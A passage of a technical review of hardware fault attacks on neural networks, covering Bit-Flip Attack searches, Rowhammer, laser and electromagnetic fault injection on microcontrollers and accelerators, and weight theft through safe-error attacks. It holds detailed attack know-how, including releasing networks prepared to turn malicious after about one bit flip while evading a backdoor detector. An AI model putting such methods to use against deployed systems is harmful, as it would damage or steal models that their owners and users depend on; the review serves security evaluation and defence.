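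On CIFAR10, Rakin and colleagues attacked four ResNets with weights of 4, 6 and 8 bits. Most runs needed fewer than 20 flips to bring accuracy below 11%, although one took 50. They saw no clear relation between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips. Accuracy does not fall to zero, because the same damaged weights process every image and the attacker cannot tailor the error to each one, as the maker of an adversarial example can.

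So few flips are enough partly because an error near the input passes through all the later layers and can grow on the way. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR10, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10.06%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.61%. Rakin and colleagues caution that this may not hold for every architecture, since the flips in ResNets were spread more evenly across the layers.

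These attacks were all simulated, but Rakin and colleagues cited earlier Rowhammer research as evidence that an attacker could flip the bits in real memory. *DeepHammer* demonstrated such an attack on real DRAM in 2020, and a later experiment used a variant of the search to guide a laser attack on a microcontroller.

### What the attacker has to know

The search requires the architecture and the exact value of every weight, since the gradients depend on both. It also requires a batch of suitable inputs. The attacker then needs a tool that can flip all the chosen bits and no others. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) distinguishes three levels of knowledge: full knowledge (which includes the training data and any defences), restricted white-box (which lacks some of this) and black-box. The BFA belongs to the restricted level because Rakin and colleagues give the attacker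 no access to the training data or training settings.

The assumption that an attacker can flip exactly the chosen bits is probably the hardest to satisfy. Dong, Qiu and colleagues point out in *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) that a Rowhammer tool such as *DeepHammer* can flip only one bit in each 4-kilobyte stretch of memory, which holds about 4,000 8-bit weights. If the search picks two bits in the same stretch, the attacker has to find a substitute for one of them.

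Targeted versions of the attack have the same requirements but a different goal. *DeepNcode* (2024) describes two of them. T-BFA can make the network misclassify images from several classes as one class, or images from one class as another. A stealthy form of the one-class version tries not to affect how the network classifies images from the remaining classes. TA-LBF makes the network give one chosen image a chosen label. It treats the choice of bits as a binary integer program, an optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1.

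Dong and colleagues adapted both methods to misclassify a single picture and ran them on 8-bit networks. On a CIFAR10 ResNet-18, T-BFA needed an average of 38 flips and TA-LBF 73. On an ImageNet ResNet-34, T-BFA needed an average of 17 and TA-LBF 7, and accuracy on other pictures fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. An attacker could therefore change one of that network's answers, with little effect on the rest, using about as many flips as it takes to ruin the whole network. The number of flips needed varies widely between networks, and both methods needed more than 90 on an ImageNet VGG-19.

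### Working without data or without all the weights

A hospital's network may be easier to obtain than the patient scans it was trained on. For such cases, *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) replaced the real images with synthetic ones derived from the network itself. Batch normalisation layers store the average and spread of the activations they received during training. The attacker starts with images of random noise, assigns each a random label, and adjusts the images until their activations have a similar average and spread to the stored values and the network gives them the assigned labels. The attacker then runs the ordinary BFA on these images.

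With synthetic images, four flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 75.96% to 13.94%. After 30 flips, its average accuracy was 3.6%, about the same as the 3.94% that the BFA reached with real images. In the other three tests, real images lowered accuracy further. For a VGG16 on CIFAR10, for example, 30 flips left accuracy at 24.3% with synthetic images and 11.5% with real ones. The method also depends on the stored batch normalisation statistics. Software that prepares a network for a small device often merges batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights, so an attacker who copies the model from such a device might not find these statistics.

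Missing weights are a more serious obstacle. An attacker can sometimes recover part of a network through a side channel, an unintended leak such as the timing of memory accesses, but rarely every bit. In *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2024) found that the BFA failed to reduce accuracy when run on partly recovered networks. Their alternative, B3FA, needs neither gradients nor data. It fills in the unknown bits so that each weight is as close to zero as possible, because most trained weights are small. It then finds the filter with the largest weights relative to its size and flips the top bit of that filter's largest weight.

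For a weight near the top of the range, this flip has the opposite effect to the one in the toy example. It changes a stored value of 120 to −8, which almost removes one of the filter's strongest weights. The attack can work with partial knowledge of the weights, but it weakens quickly as more of them are missing. With 80% of a MobileNetV2 recovered, 20 flips lowered its CIFAR-100 accuracy from 69.84% to 9%. With 60% recovered, the same number of flips left it at about 50%.

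### Preparing the network during training

Dong and colleagues reduced the number of flips by assuming that the attacker also controls training. The attacker might be an employee who trains a company's model or someone who publishes one on a public website. The attacker optimises two networks together, one to release and one malicious. The released network classifies everything correctly, including one chosen picture, while the malicious one mislabels that picture. The optimisation also penalises differences between the networks, so they end up differing by only about one bit. Once the victim has installed the released network, the attacker flips the differing bit or bits.

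On the 8-bit CIFAR10 ResNet-18, this took an average of 1.17 bit flips, compared with 48 when the same method started from an ordinary network. On the ImageNet ResNet-34, the average was 1.02. These figures are counts of the bits that differ between the two models, so they do not show that an attacker could flip those bits on a real device. One published backdoor detector, DF-TND, flagged none of the released networks, which contain no backdoor until the bits are flipped.

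The prepared attack often fails if the victim changes the weights. Dong and colleagues trained the released networks a little further (fine-tuning) on 128 clean images, after which the planned flip worked in only about 30% of cases on average. An attacker with access to the new weights could run a new search on the fine-tuned network, where T-BFA needed about 5 flips on ResNet-18 instead of 38.

### Attacking the code of a compiled network

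Some networks are compiled into machine instructions before they run. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, showed that an attacker can flip bits in those instructions without changing the weights. For example, one flip might make a loop end after its first pass, so that the program skips most of a layer's multiplications. The attacker needs to know the architecture, which is often public, but not the weights or the training data.

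To find such bits, the attacker builds several networks with the victim's architecture, trains each on a different set of random noise images with random labels, and compiles them with the same compiler. The attacker then looks for bits that reduce all of these networks to chance accuracy when flipped. Noise is sufficient because the attacker only needs trained weights, since trained networks are more likely to share harmful bits with one another than with untrained ones. About 70% of the bits found this way also ruined the victim, compared with about 2% of randomly chosen code bits.

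Unlike the simulated searches, this attack also ran on real hardware. Chen and colleagues used Rowhammer on DDR4, a common type of DRAM, and needed 1.4 flips on average to reduce a network's accuracy to chance. The first flip was enough in 71.1% of attacks, and three flips were enough in 95.6%.

The attacker also doesn't need to flip one exact bit, because each compiled network had 16,599 vulnerable bits on average, and the attacker can choose one where the memory chip is weak. Quantising the weights gave limited protection. In the 8-bit-style compiled version of ResNet50 for CIFAR10, 2.17% of the code bits were vulnerable, compared with 2.59% in the full-precision version, although the share was lower in the two other quantised networks. The attacker still has to run a program on the victim's machine and send queries to the network, and some flips cause a crash.

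### How stable the flip counts are

Rakin and colleagues repeated each ImageNet attack with different images but on the same trained network, so their figure of 13 comes from a single trained ResNet-18. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much such counts depend on training. They trained an 8-bit ResNet-20 and an 8-bit VGG-11 five times each on CIFAR10, changing only the random starting weights, and attacked each version five times. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the five versions of each network.

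| Accuracy to reach | Flips, ResNet-20 | Flips, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

Most of the flips, and most of the variation, occur as accuracy falls from 25% to 11%. A classifier with 25% accuracy is already useless, so few attackers would need to go further. Hector and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of flips or reporting several accuracy levels, especially for physical attacks, where each additional fault takes effort and may trigger an alarm. They also warn that a defence can look effective when the improvement is no larger than the normal difference between two training runs.

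An odd case from an earlier study shows how much a model's weights can affect the number of flips needed. The researchers had reported both 56.6 and 16.4 flips for the same VGG-11, and later released a version that needed only 10. Hector and colleagues found that almost all the weights in that version were close to zero, except for one per layer with a magnitude of about 3. In this quantisation scheme, the largest weight in a layer sets the scale, S, which is therefore about 3/127, or 0.024. Flipping a top bit then shifts a weight by about 3, which is far larger than most of the layer's weights. None of the five VGG-11 versions that Hector and colleagues trained had this pattern.

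Architecture also affects where the damaging bits are. In the convolutional networks, flips in the early layers caused most of the damage, and the first layer of VGG-11 accounted for half of it. In a fully connected network for MNIST, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, the result varied with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When the network was trained with a rate of 0.01, every flip the search selected was in the last layer. With a rate of 0.1, the flips were spread over three layers, and the number needed to reduce accuracy to chance changed by about 45.

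Hector and colleagues then added one convolutional layer to the front of this network. The standard search still concentrated on the last layer, but when they restricted it to the new first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to lower accuracy to 20%. The search evaluates one flip at a time, so it can miss combinations that do serious damage only after several flips. A high flip count from the BFA is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust, because a better search may need far fewer.

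### Language models

Recent studies have extended these questions to language models, where the results depend strongly on model size. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes a software experiment on the INT8 weights of OPT-125M, which has about 125 million parameters. Each of 500 trials flipped random bits at a rate of three in ten thousand, or many thousands of flips per trial. In 26 trials, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose above 100, and in the worst trial it reached 6,442. Some of these failures could be reproduced by flipping a single bit, so random flips can occasionally hit a critical weight even in an integer format. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True* (2025) compares models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. After 5,000 flips, the smallest had an accuracy of 4.8% and the largest still had 58.4%. The same number of flips affects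 a much smaller share of a large model, so this does not show that large models tolerate a higher error rate, but the number of flips matters more than the share to an attacker who must produce each one physically.

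## Laser faults on microcontrollers

The Bit-Flip Attack requires changing only the chosen bits, and a laser comes closest to doing this on a microcontroller. In 2018 a team in Singapore used a laser to make a chip skip instructions while it computed a network's activation functions. A French team used a laser in 2021 to change single bits of data, and in 2023 to corrupt 8-bit weights in small working networks.

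### How light changes a bit

Once the attacker has opened the chip's package, laser light can enter the silicon and release electrons, leaving positively charged gaps called holes. In most places the electrons and holes recombine with no effect. But a transistor contains junctions between two differently treated kinds of silicon. When the voltage across a junction is in the direction that blocks current, the junction's electric field pulls the electrons and holes apart, and a brief current flows. In slides on laser fault injection, Dutertre (2018) identifies these junctions as the places where a chip is sensitive to the beam.

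In ordinary logic circuits, this photocurrent can turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, depending on which transistor the beam hits. In flash memory it works in only one direction because of how flash represents a bit. Each cell is a transistor with an insulated floating gate that can hold electrons. *Reference circuit for sense amplifier*, a patent on an older, related type of memory, explains that electrons on the gate stop the transistor from conducting, which the circuit reads as a 0. A cell without this charge conducts and is read as a 1.

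The reading circuit distinguishes charged cells from uncharged ones by comparing each cell's current with a reference. Suppose the reference is 10 units, a charged cell passes 1 unit, an uncharged cell passes 20, and the laser adds 15. The charged cell now passes 16 units, so the circuit outputs a 1 instead of a 0. The uncharged cell passes 35 and still gives a 1. Since light only adds current, the laser can force a 1 but not a 0. The electrons stay on the gate, so the stored copy does not change.

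*Laser-induced Single-bit Faults in Flash Memory* (Colombier, Menu and colleagues, 2018) showed single-bit faults on a 32-bit microcontroller while the processor was fetching instructions. *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* (2020) reports the same faults in both code and data, in flash memory from two manufacturers. The laser beam could be more than 20 micrometres wide, far wider than the chip's smallest features, and still change only one bit.

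Flash holds both instructions and weights, so the effect of a laser fault depends on which the processor is reading at that moment. If the laser changes a bit of an instruction, the processor receives a different instruction. If that instruction is invalid or does nothing relevant, the result is an instruction skip. If the laser changes a bit of a weight, the program runs normally but with a wrong weight.

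### Skipped instructions in *DeepLaser*

*DeepLaser* attacked an ATmega328P, the 8-bit microcontroller on the Arduino UNO hobby board. The team wrote three small networks in C, each with 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, using 32-bit floating-point numbers. The hidden layer used a different activation function in each network: ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. The team fired one laser pulse per activation function and tried every moment of the function's running time, which in some cases covered more than 2,000 instructions. When the output changed, they matched the pulse's timing to the compiled code to identify which instruction the chip had skipped.

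| Activation function | Skipped instruction | Correct output y becomes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | jump past the code that stores 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | change of sign in the exponent | 1 − y |
| Tanh | change of sign in the exponent | −y |

The ReLU program stores the neuron's sum if it is positive and stores 0 otherwise. In the compiled code, the instructions for the positive case come first and end with a jump over the instructions that store 0. If a fault makes the processor skip this jump, it stores the sum and then overwrites it with 0. Sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and a fault that skips the change of sign makes the program compute 1/(1 + e^x), so a neuron that should output 0.9 outputs 0.1.

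The team also attacked softmax in the output layer, but the chip then produced either no output or invalid values. As Dumont and colleagues noted in 2021, softmax rescales the scores without changing their order, so the weights and biases just before it are better targets.

To estimate the effect on a useful network, *DeepLaser* simulated the same errors in networks trained on MNIST. These had three hidden layers of 500 neurons and a fourth with between 15 and 80. The faults hit randomly chosen neurons in the fourth layer. For more than half of the attacks to cause a wrong answer, they had to fault at least half of that layer's neurons if it used sigmoid or tanh, and at least three quarters if it used ReLU. In a layer of 80 neurons, that means 40 or 60 well-timed pulses during one prediction. ReLU probably needs more because many ReLU neurons already output 0 for any given image, so forcing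 them to 0 changes nothing.

*DeepLaser* showed that a laser can disable or invert a single neuron on a chip, but left open whether it could do this to dozens of neurons in one run. The team faulted only one activation function at a time, and the network on the chip had random weights, so the experiment could not measure any loss of accuracy. The MNIST networks were simulated and would not have fitted on the chip. Their first layer alone has 392,000 weights, which take up about 1.6 megabytes in FP32, while the ATmega328P has 32 kilobytes of flash.

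The same group's follow-up, *Experimental Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Fault Injection Attacks* (Hou, Breier and colleagues, 2019), compares several attack strategies. According to Dumont and colleagues' summary, a strategy with many faults had to fault up to 40% of the layer's neurons to cause 50% misclassification. Faulting a single neuron could sometimes be enough, but such a neuron was not guaranteed to exist. Gaine and colleagues later used a laser to skip instructions in a trained network on a 32-bit chip.

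### From a test word to a working network

The French team moved from instructions to data. In 2021, Dumont and colleagues ran a short program on a 32-bit Cortex-M3 microcontroller that read one word from flash. The word was all zeros when they were testing for bits forced to 1, and all ones when they were testing for bits forced to 0. As the laser moved along one axis of the memory, it set each of the 32 bits in turn. Moving it along the other axis did not change which bit was set.

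The layout of flash explains this pattern. The cells form a grid, and a wire called a bit line carries the current of one bit position for many words. Extra current has the same effect anywhere along that wire, so the attacker chooses the bit by aiming the laser and the word by timing the pulse. Dumont and colleagues used a second beam to set two chosen bits of the word at once.

The researchers had not yet attacked a network on real hardware, and they considered the input a promising target. In a simulated attack on a CIFAR10 ResNet, they picked ten sensitive pixels in a photograph of a horse and found 19 bits in those pixels that led to a wrong label when flipped. On a microcontroller, though, inputs and activations are in SRAM, the chip's working memory. A laser can force SRAM bits to either value, but the effect depends on the exact point it hits, and an attacker would have to locate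 that point for every cell. The weights are easier to reach because they are in flash, which has a more regular layout.

In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) applied the method to complete networks with 8-bit weights on the same type of chip. Each 32-bit word holds four weights, so the weights form four columns in the memory, with weights 0, 4, 8 and so on in the first column and weights 1, 5, 9 and so on in the second. A beam aimed at one bit line can set one bit position in one column. Because the beam stays in place during a prediction, it can reach only a quarter of the weights. A second beam aimed at another column raises this to half.

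The researchers started with a network that identifies three species of iris from four measurements of a flower. It had four hidden neurons and 96% accuracy. They fired the laser whenever the processor loaded a weight and tested 50 flowers at each position of the beam. At the most harmful position, the laser set only five bits and reduced accuracy to 30%, about what guessing among three species would give. The beam did the most damage when it hit the most significant bits. Those bits are already 1 in negative weights, so setting them has no effect, which helps explain why a beam aimed at many weights changed so few. With two beams, up to 12 bits changed, and faults in the less significant bits did more damage than with one beam.

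The larger network recognised MNIST digits with 92% accuracy. When the laser again fired at every weight, accuracy fell by at most 65.5%, when 25 bits were set. At some positions accuracy rose slightly. The beam was wider than a bit line, so in this fuller memory the effects of neighbouring bits overlapped and only those of the top bits could be clearly distinguished.

### The Bit-Flip Attack with half its moves missing

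Firing at every weight is wasteful and may be impractical with a larger network, so Dumont and colleagues adapted the Bit-Flip Attack to choose the weights. The original search flips bits in both directions, but a laser on flash memory can only change a 0 to a 1. Their version, the Bit-Set Constrained Attack, also ranks bits by gradient, then discards those that are already 1 and those outside the bit line under the beam. It sets the best remaining bit, recomputes the ranking and repeats, up to a limit of 20 bits. The researchers ran the search in software for every column and bit position and kept the combination that did the most damage.

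The laser was aimed at the top bit of the second column and fired only when the processor read one of the 20 selected weights. Setting five bits to 1, or 0.1% of the network's bits, reduced accuracy from 92% to 39%, and setting ten reduced it to 25%. Further faults had no additional effect, presumably because the influential weights in that column had already been changed.

This is an end-to-end demonstration. The measured accuracy closely followed the simulation but was slightly lower, which the researchers attribute to the beam affecting nearby cells. For this chip, a simulation restricted to bit-sets in one column predicted the real attack well. A simulation with unrestricted flips would have included changes that the laser could not make.

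The networks were very small. The MNIST network had 620 parameters, which were the weights and biases of ten hidden neurons and ten outputs. Even to reach 92% accuracy, the researchers had to compress each image from 784 pixels to 50 numbers before feeding it to the network. The image classifier that Gaine and colleagues attacked has more than a hundred times as many parameters, and ResNet-18 has almost 12 million.

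Dumont and colleagues defend their choice of simple fully connected networks by pointing out that many real applications on microcontrollers use them. They argue that the complexity of the chip is what limits the attack, since the hard part is finding out how its flash is organised, and that the Bit-Flip Attack already works on much deeper models. This is reasonable for the search for which bits to attack, but their experiments do not test whether it holds for the laser. A fully connected network uses each weight once per prediction, while a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the image. If the software reads the weight from flash again each time, the laser has to hit every read to have the same effect as a flipped bit in memory.

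The researchers also had access that an outside attacker would lack. They had the source code of the inference library and added a signal just before the weight was loaded to time the laser pulse. They could also read out each weight to check the fault.

### Stealing weights: *SNIFF* and the safe-error attack

A laser can also help an attacker copy a network. *SNIFF* (2020) was the first proposal to steal weights with faults. It simulated an attack on networks whose owner had retrained only the last layer of a public model. The attacker buys a legal copy of the product and knows every layer except the last, so they can calculate that layer's inputs. They then flip the sign of one weight and compare the network's output probabilities before and after.

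Suppose an input I reaches an output neuron through the unknown weight w. Reversing the sign of w lowers the neuron's score by 2Iw. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiation, so the odds of that class, z/(1 − z), fall by a factor of e^(2Iw). If z is the correct probability and z′ the faulty one, then

w = (1/2I) × ln( [z/(1 − z)] / [z′/(1 − z′)] )

For example, if I is 2 and the fault lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.31, the odds fall from 1.5 to about 0.45 and the weight is about 0.3. One fault and two runs are enough to recover each weight. In software, with 64-bit floating-point numbers, the error was at most 10^(−13). *SNIFF* also measured a real Cortex-M3 chip's electromagnetic emissions and could distinguish the individual multiplications, which would help an attacker time the faults, but it did not inject any faults into the chip.

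The formula requires a number format with a separate sign bit. In INT8, flipping the top bit always changes the weight by 128 steps, so the size of the change gives no information about the weight's magnitude, and the direction gives only its sign. An 8-bit device may also round its output probabilities to a few levels.

Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, used a method that suits such devices. The safe-error attack comes from cryptography. The attacker forces one secret bit to 1 and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the bit must have been 0. In a cipher, an unchanged output means that the key bit was already 1. In a neural network it may also mean that the changed weight had no visible effect:

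| Secret bit | Forced to | Output scores | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | change | the bit is 0 |
| 0 | 1 | stay the same | unknown |
| 1 | 1 | stay the same | unknown |

The attacker can reduce this uncertainty by choosing suitable inputs. When a network is completely confident about an image, rounding hides small changes in the scores. In simulations with a fully connected MNIST network of 109,184 parameters, images with confident predictions revealed an average of 131 bits each, and images with uncertain predictions revealed 8,438. Random noise mostly produced uncertain predictions in this network but almost never in a convolutional network for CIFAR10. For the CIFAR10 network, Hector and colleagues created inputs with uncertain predictions using a search that needs only the network's outputs.

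The attack can infer some of the remaining bits. If forcing a low bit to 1 changes the output, forcing a higher bit of the same weight from 0 to 1 should also change it, because that changes the weight more. So if forcing a higher bit to 1 has no effect, that bit was probably already 1. For example, in a weight of 125, stored as 01111101, the attack finds the two 0s directly and infers the five 1s between them, leaving only the lowest bit unknown. This inference raised the share of recovered bits in the convolutional network from 47% to 80%, with an error rate below 1%.

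The attacker then trains a substitute network on 8% of the original data, keeping each weight within the range that the recovered bits allow. With at least 90% of the top bits recovered, the convolutional substitute reached 75.27% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for the original, and the two agreed on 85.58% of test images. With 60% of the top bits, its accuracy was only 40.55%. Hector and colleagues do not report how well a network trained on the same 8% would do without any stolen bits, so it is hard to tell how much the stolen bits improved accuracy. Adversarial examples give stronger evidence of a close copy, because images altered to fool the substitute also reduced the original's accuracy to 1.83%.

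These results are simulated. Hector and colleagues also ran a first test with the laser, on the small MNIST network from the earlier experiment, and recovered 90% of the top bits with 15 inputs. It took three hours, because the attack needs a separate prediction for each combination of bit and input:

time = inputs × bits × time per prediction

With 15 inputs, 4,960 bits and 0.15 seconds per prediction, testing every bit with every input would take 3.1 hours. Testing only the top bits would take about 20 minutes. The convolutional network has 89,440 parameters, and recovering 90% of its top bits took about 1,500 inputs. Even at 0.15 seconds per prediction, testing each top bit with every input would take about 230 days. Recovering only 80% of the top bits would reduce this to 150 inputs and 23 days. Faster code would shorten the test, as would skipping bits already shown to be 0, but the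 method scales poorly to larger networks.

A simple defence slows the attack further. Hector and colleagues multiplied the outputs of one layer by random factors between 0.9 and 1, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The scores then vary from run to run, so the attacker can no longer be sure that a difference in scores comes from the fault. The attacker can average out the variation, but Hector and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 1,000 faulted predictions per input.

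### Is a laser bench a realistic threat?

To repeat these experiments, an attacker needs physical access, an opened chip and an expensive laser bench. A second copy of the chip also helps with mapping the flash. *DeepLaser* acknowledges that lasers might not be possible in many situations and suggests voltage glitches, clock glitches and electromagnetic pulses as simpler alternatives.

Dumont and colleagues answer that they write as evaluators, not attackers. An evaluator assumes the worst case, an opponent with precise equipment and complete knowledge of the model, and measures how much damage a given number of faults can do. Security laboratories already use lasers this way when they certify chips. This argument justifies using lasers for measurement, but it does not show that such attacks are likely outside a laboratory. As far as the researchers knew in 2023, nobody had used real faults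 to test the published defences against the Bit-Flip Attack.

Laser attacks on commercial products without the designer's help are possible, but they take considerable effort. In *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, Hériveaux evaluated a security chip from a hardware wallet, a device that stores the keys to cryptocurrency. On a later chip, an attempt to bypass the check that protects secret data caused only errors and crashes. *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) describes how he eventually broke that chip with several faults. Attacking a wallet can be worth the effort because one success may reveal a key worth a lot of money.

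Among attacks on neural networks, laser faults seem best suited to model theft. The attacker can buy a product, open it in a laboratory and work on it for weeks, and the copied model remains useful even if the chip is destroyed. Causing wrong predictions seems much less practical. The bit-set disappears after each read, so the laser has to be in place and firing whenever the attacker wants a wrong answer, which rules out targets such as a camera on a wall or a sensor in a moving car. Dutertre, Pommies and Bertrand report in *Tampering with the flash memory of microcontrollers* that laser light during reads can also change the stored contents of flash. They describe this as a threat to firmware, passwords and keys, but weights are stored in the same memory, and an attacker who could alter them permanently could close the device and return it to use without the laser.

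## Electromagnetic pulses

Unlike most laser attacks, an electromagnetic pulse attack does not require opening the chip's package, because the magnetic field passes through the plastic. However, it gives the attacker much less control over which bits change. Gaine and colleagues used both methods on the same microcontroller in 2023. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers used pulses to attack a commercial accelerator and weights stored in non-volatile memory, and to trigger a backdoor.

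### Faults through a closed package

The attacker places a small coil, typically one to four millimetres wide, just above the chip and sends a brief, strong current through the coil. Its magnetic field rises and falls in a fraction of a microsecond. This changing field induces voltages in the many loops formed by the chip's supply and signal lines, and faster changes induce higher voltages.

This voltage can slow signals, so that a circuit stores an old or unfinished value. According to Breier and colleagues, it can also push transistors past the threshold at which they switch, or disturb the lines that carry data between parts of the chip. It is usually hard to tell which of these happened. Kučerák and colleagues note that nobody fully understands how a pulse turns into a particular logical error in any commercial chip.

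The coil's position still matters a great deal. On a 4-by-4-millimetre chip, Gaine and colleagues found only one patch, 200 by 100 micrometres or about one eight-hundredth of the surface, where a pulse made the processor skip an instruction. The laser worked at different points. Finding the right place took more effort with the coil because the pulses often froze or restarted the board. The field also reaches many wires at once, so it is poorly suited to setting one chosen bit of a word, which Dumont and colleagues did with a laser.

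Gaine and colleagues put the cost of their electromagnetic bench at about 30,000 euros and the laser bench at about 100,000 euros. Much cheaper equipment exists. Breier and Hou (2022) report in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really* that fault injection devices often cost less than a thousand dollars, and Kučerák and colleagues used the mechanism of a 3D printer to move their coil.

### One skipped instruction in a clothing classifier

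Gaine and colleagues attacked a Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit microcontroller, running a complete convolutional network with 8-bit weights. The network sorts small greyscale pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset into ten categories. It has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 48 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 24 and 10 neurons, for a total of 70,914 parameters. In full precision it was 91% accurate. On the chip, accuracy ranged from 77% to 88% depending on the set of test pictures, partly because some integers overflowed in the inference library. The researchers used the set of 100 pictures with the lowest accuracy, 77%, after checking in simulation that other sets gave similar results.

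In the first convolutional layer, skipping the branch instruction ended the loop over the filters early. The later the loop ended, the less accuracy fell. If it ended at the 17th of the 32 filters, accuracy was still between 75% and 82% across the five test sets, although the chip had left out almost half of the layer. Gaine and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and suggest that the first filters in this network capture most of the useful features. Training does not normally sort filters by importance, so another network might have its most useful filters at the end of the loop.

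In a simulation that left out one filter, accuracy fell by up to 20%, depending on the filter. An attacker could make the same chip skip a filter by causing the processor to repeat the instruction that advances the loop counter, but the researchers did not try this with real pulses.

Accuracy with real pulses differed greatly from the simulation only at filters 14 and 19, where the board crashed. The laser is more precise than the pulses, but setting its position and delay for each filter was so difficult that the researchers tested only an exit at the first filter, which reduced accuracy to 10%.

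They also attacked the biases of the first fully connected layer. The fault corrupted the instruction that stores a neuron's bias, so the neuron's sum started from a memory address, which is far larger than any real bias. This resembles the Single Bias Attack that Liu, Wei and colleagues simulated in 2017, except that here the attacker could not choose the size of the error. The table gives the accuracy after one fault in each of the first four neurons.

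| Method | Neuron 0 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 26% | 40% | 28% |
| Laser | 37% | 26% | 41% | 28% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | 40% | 37% | 56% | 35% |

The laser results match the simulation to within one picture. The electromagnetic pulses produced different wrong values and did less damage, but they still lowered the network's accuracy by 21 to 42 percentage points. With a fault in neuron 0, the network labelled about half the pictures "T-shirt". Gaine and colleagues conclude that an attacker can easily force a prediction by choosing which bias to corrupt. This somewhat overstates the attacker's control, because about half the pictures received another label and the attacker can only target labels that a fault in some neuron makes more likely. In simulation, a simple check that reset the bias whenever the neuron's output left a fixed range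 restored the original accuracy.

The third target was ReLU in the same layer. *DeepLaser* had forced neurons to zero, but Gaine and colleagues found in simulations that skipping the instructions that store the zero, which lets negative sums through, did more harm. The laser lowered accuracy only from 77% to 74%, as the simulation had predicted, while the electromagnetic pulses lowered it to 61%. The pulses had also set some positive outputs to zero, an error that appeared neither in the simulation nor with the laser. A simulation of the intended fault can therefore underestimate an electromagnetic attack, because the pulse may cause other faults as well.

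These results depend on how the library implements each layer. Gaine and colleagues also simulated a version that used CMSIS-NN, a faster set of routines from the chip designer ARM. In that simulation, skipping one instruction in the first convolutional layer made the network classify 98 of 100 pictures as "T-shirt". They also note that the loops emit a recognisable electromagnetic pattern, which an attacker without access to the code might use to time the pulse.

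### The memory effect

When the loop ended at one of the first filters, the network repeated its answer to the previous picture. A convolutional layer writes its results to an area of RAM, and the next layer reads them from there. If the convolution never runs, that area still holds the results for the previous picture, and the next layer processes those instead. With ten equally common classes, a network that always repeated its previous answer would score 10%, the same accuracy as random guessing.

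Gaine and colleagues suggest that an intruder could exploit this at a door with face recognition by stepping up just after an authorised person and triggering the fault. The device would repeat its last prediction and let the intruder in. The attack would leave no trace in the chip, because the next normal prediction overwrites the old results. It needs a well-timed pulse at the right spot on the chip, and the experiment used pictures of clothes rather than faces. Clearing the RAM between predictions prevents the attack, and counting the instructions each prediction takes would reveal the shortened loop.

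### The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2

Researchers cannot read the code or add timing signals on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, as they can on a development board, because Intel has published no layout of its chip and no interface for reading the chip's internal state. Bhasin, Jap and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, were the first to cause wrong predictions on it. They removed the stick's plastic case but left the chip's package intact. The stick ran a small network for MNIST digits, and a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, signalled the start of each prediction. Because the timing varied from run to run, they covered the whole prediction with bursts of 50 pulses.

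The researchers made ten million injections in total, and most of the resulting faults were crashes and other failures. They then repeated the injection 100 times with parameters that had worked: 47% of the attempts had no effect, 32% caused a system error and 21% caused a wrong prediction. Because the 21% success rate followed a long search, an attacker who starts with an unfamiliar device should expect a far lower one.

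Two kinds of fault caused wrong predictions. In one, a few values in the first fully connected layer jumped from about −2 to more than 2,000, and the network gave a wrong digit a probability of 1. In the other, many values after the second convolutional layer shifted by about 1 on average. For a picture of a 5, this lowered the probability of "5" from 0.98 to 0.24, below the 0.34 for "3". A third kind of fault slightly changed about 300 values in the first layer, and the prediction stayed correct.

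Kučerák and colleagues (2026) studied the same device with single pulses and much larger networks, all trained on ImageNet. They mapped the chip in about 16,000 search trials and found two sensitive spots about seven millimetres apart. Pulses between the spots mostly made the stick hang. At one spot, they then tested each network with 256 pulses during inference and another 256 about a second before inference started, and measured accuracy on 512 images after each pulse. The table gives the share of pulses that led to each outcome, with most figures rounded to whole percentages. A small change means a difference of 1 to 50 percentage points in accuracy.

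| Network | Pulse | No change | Small change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | during | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | during | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | during | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | before | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | before | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | before | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

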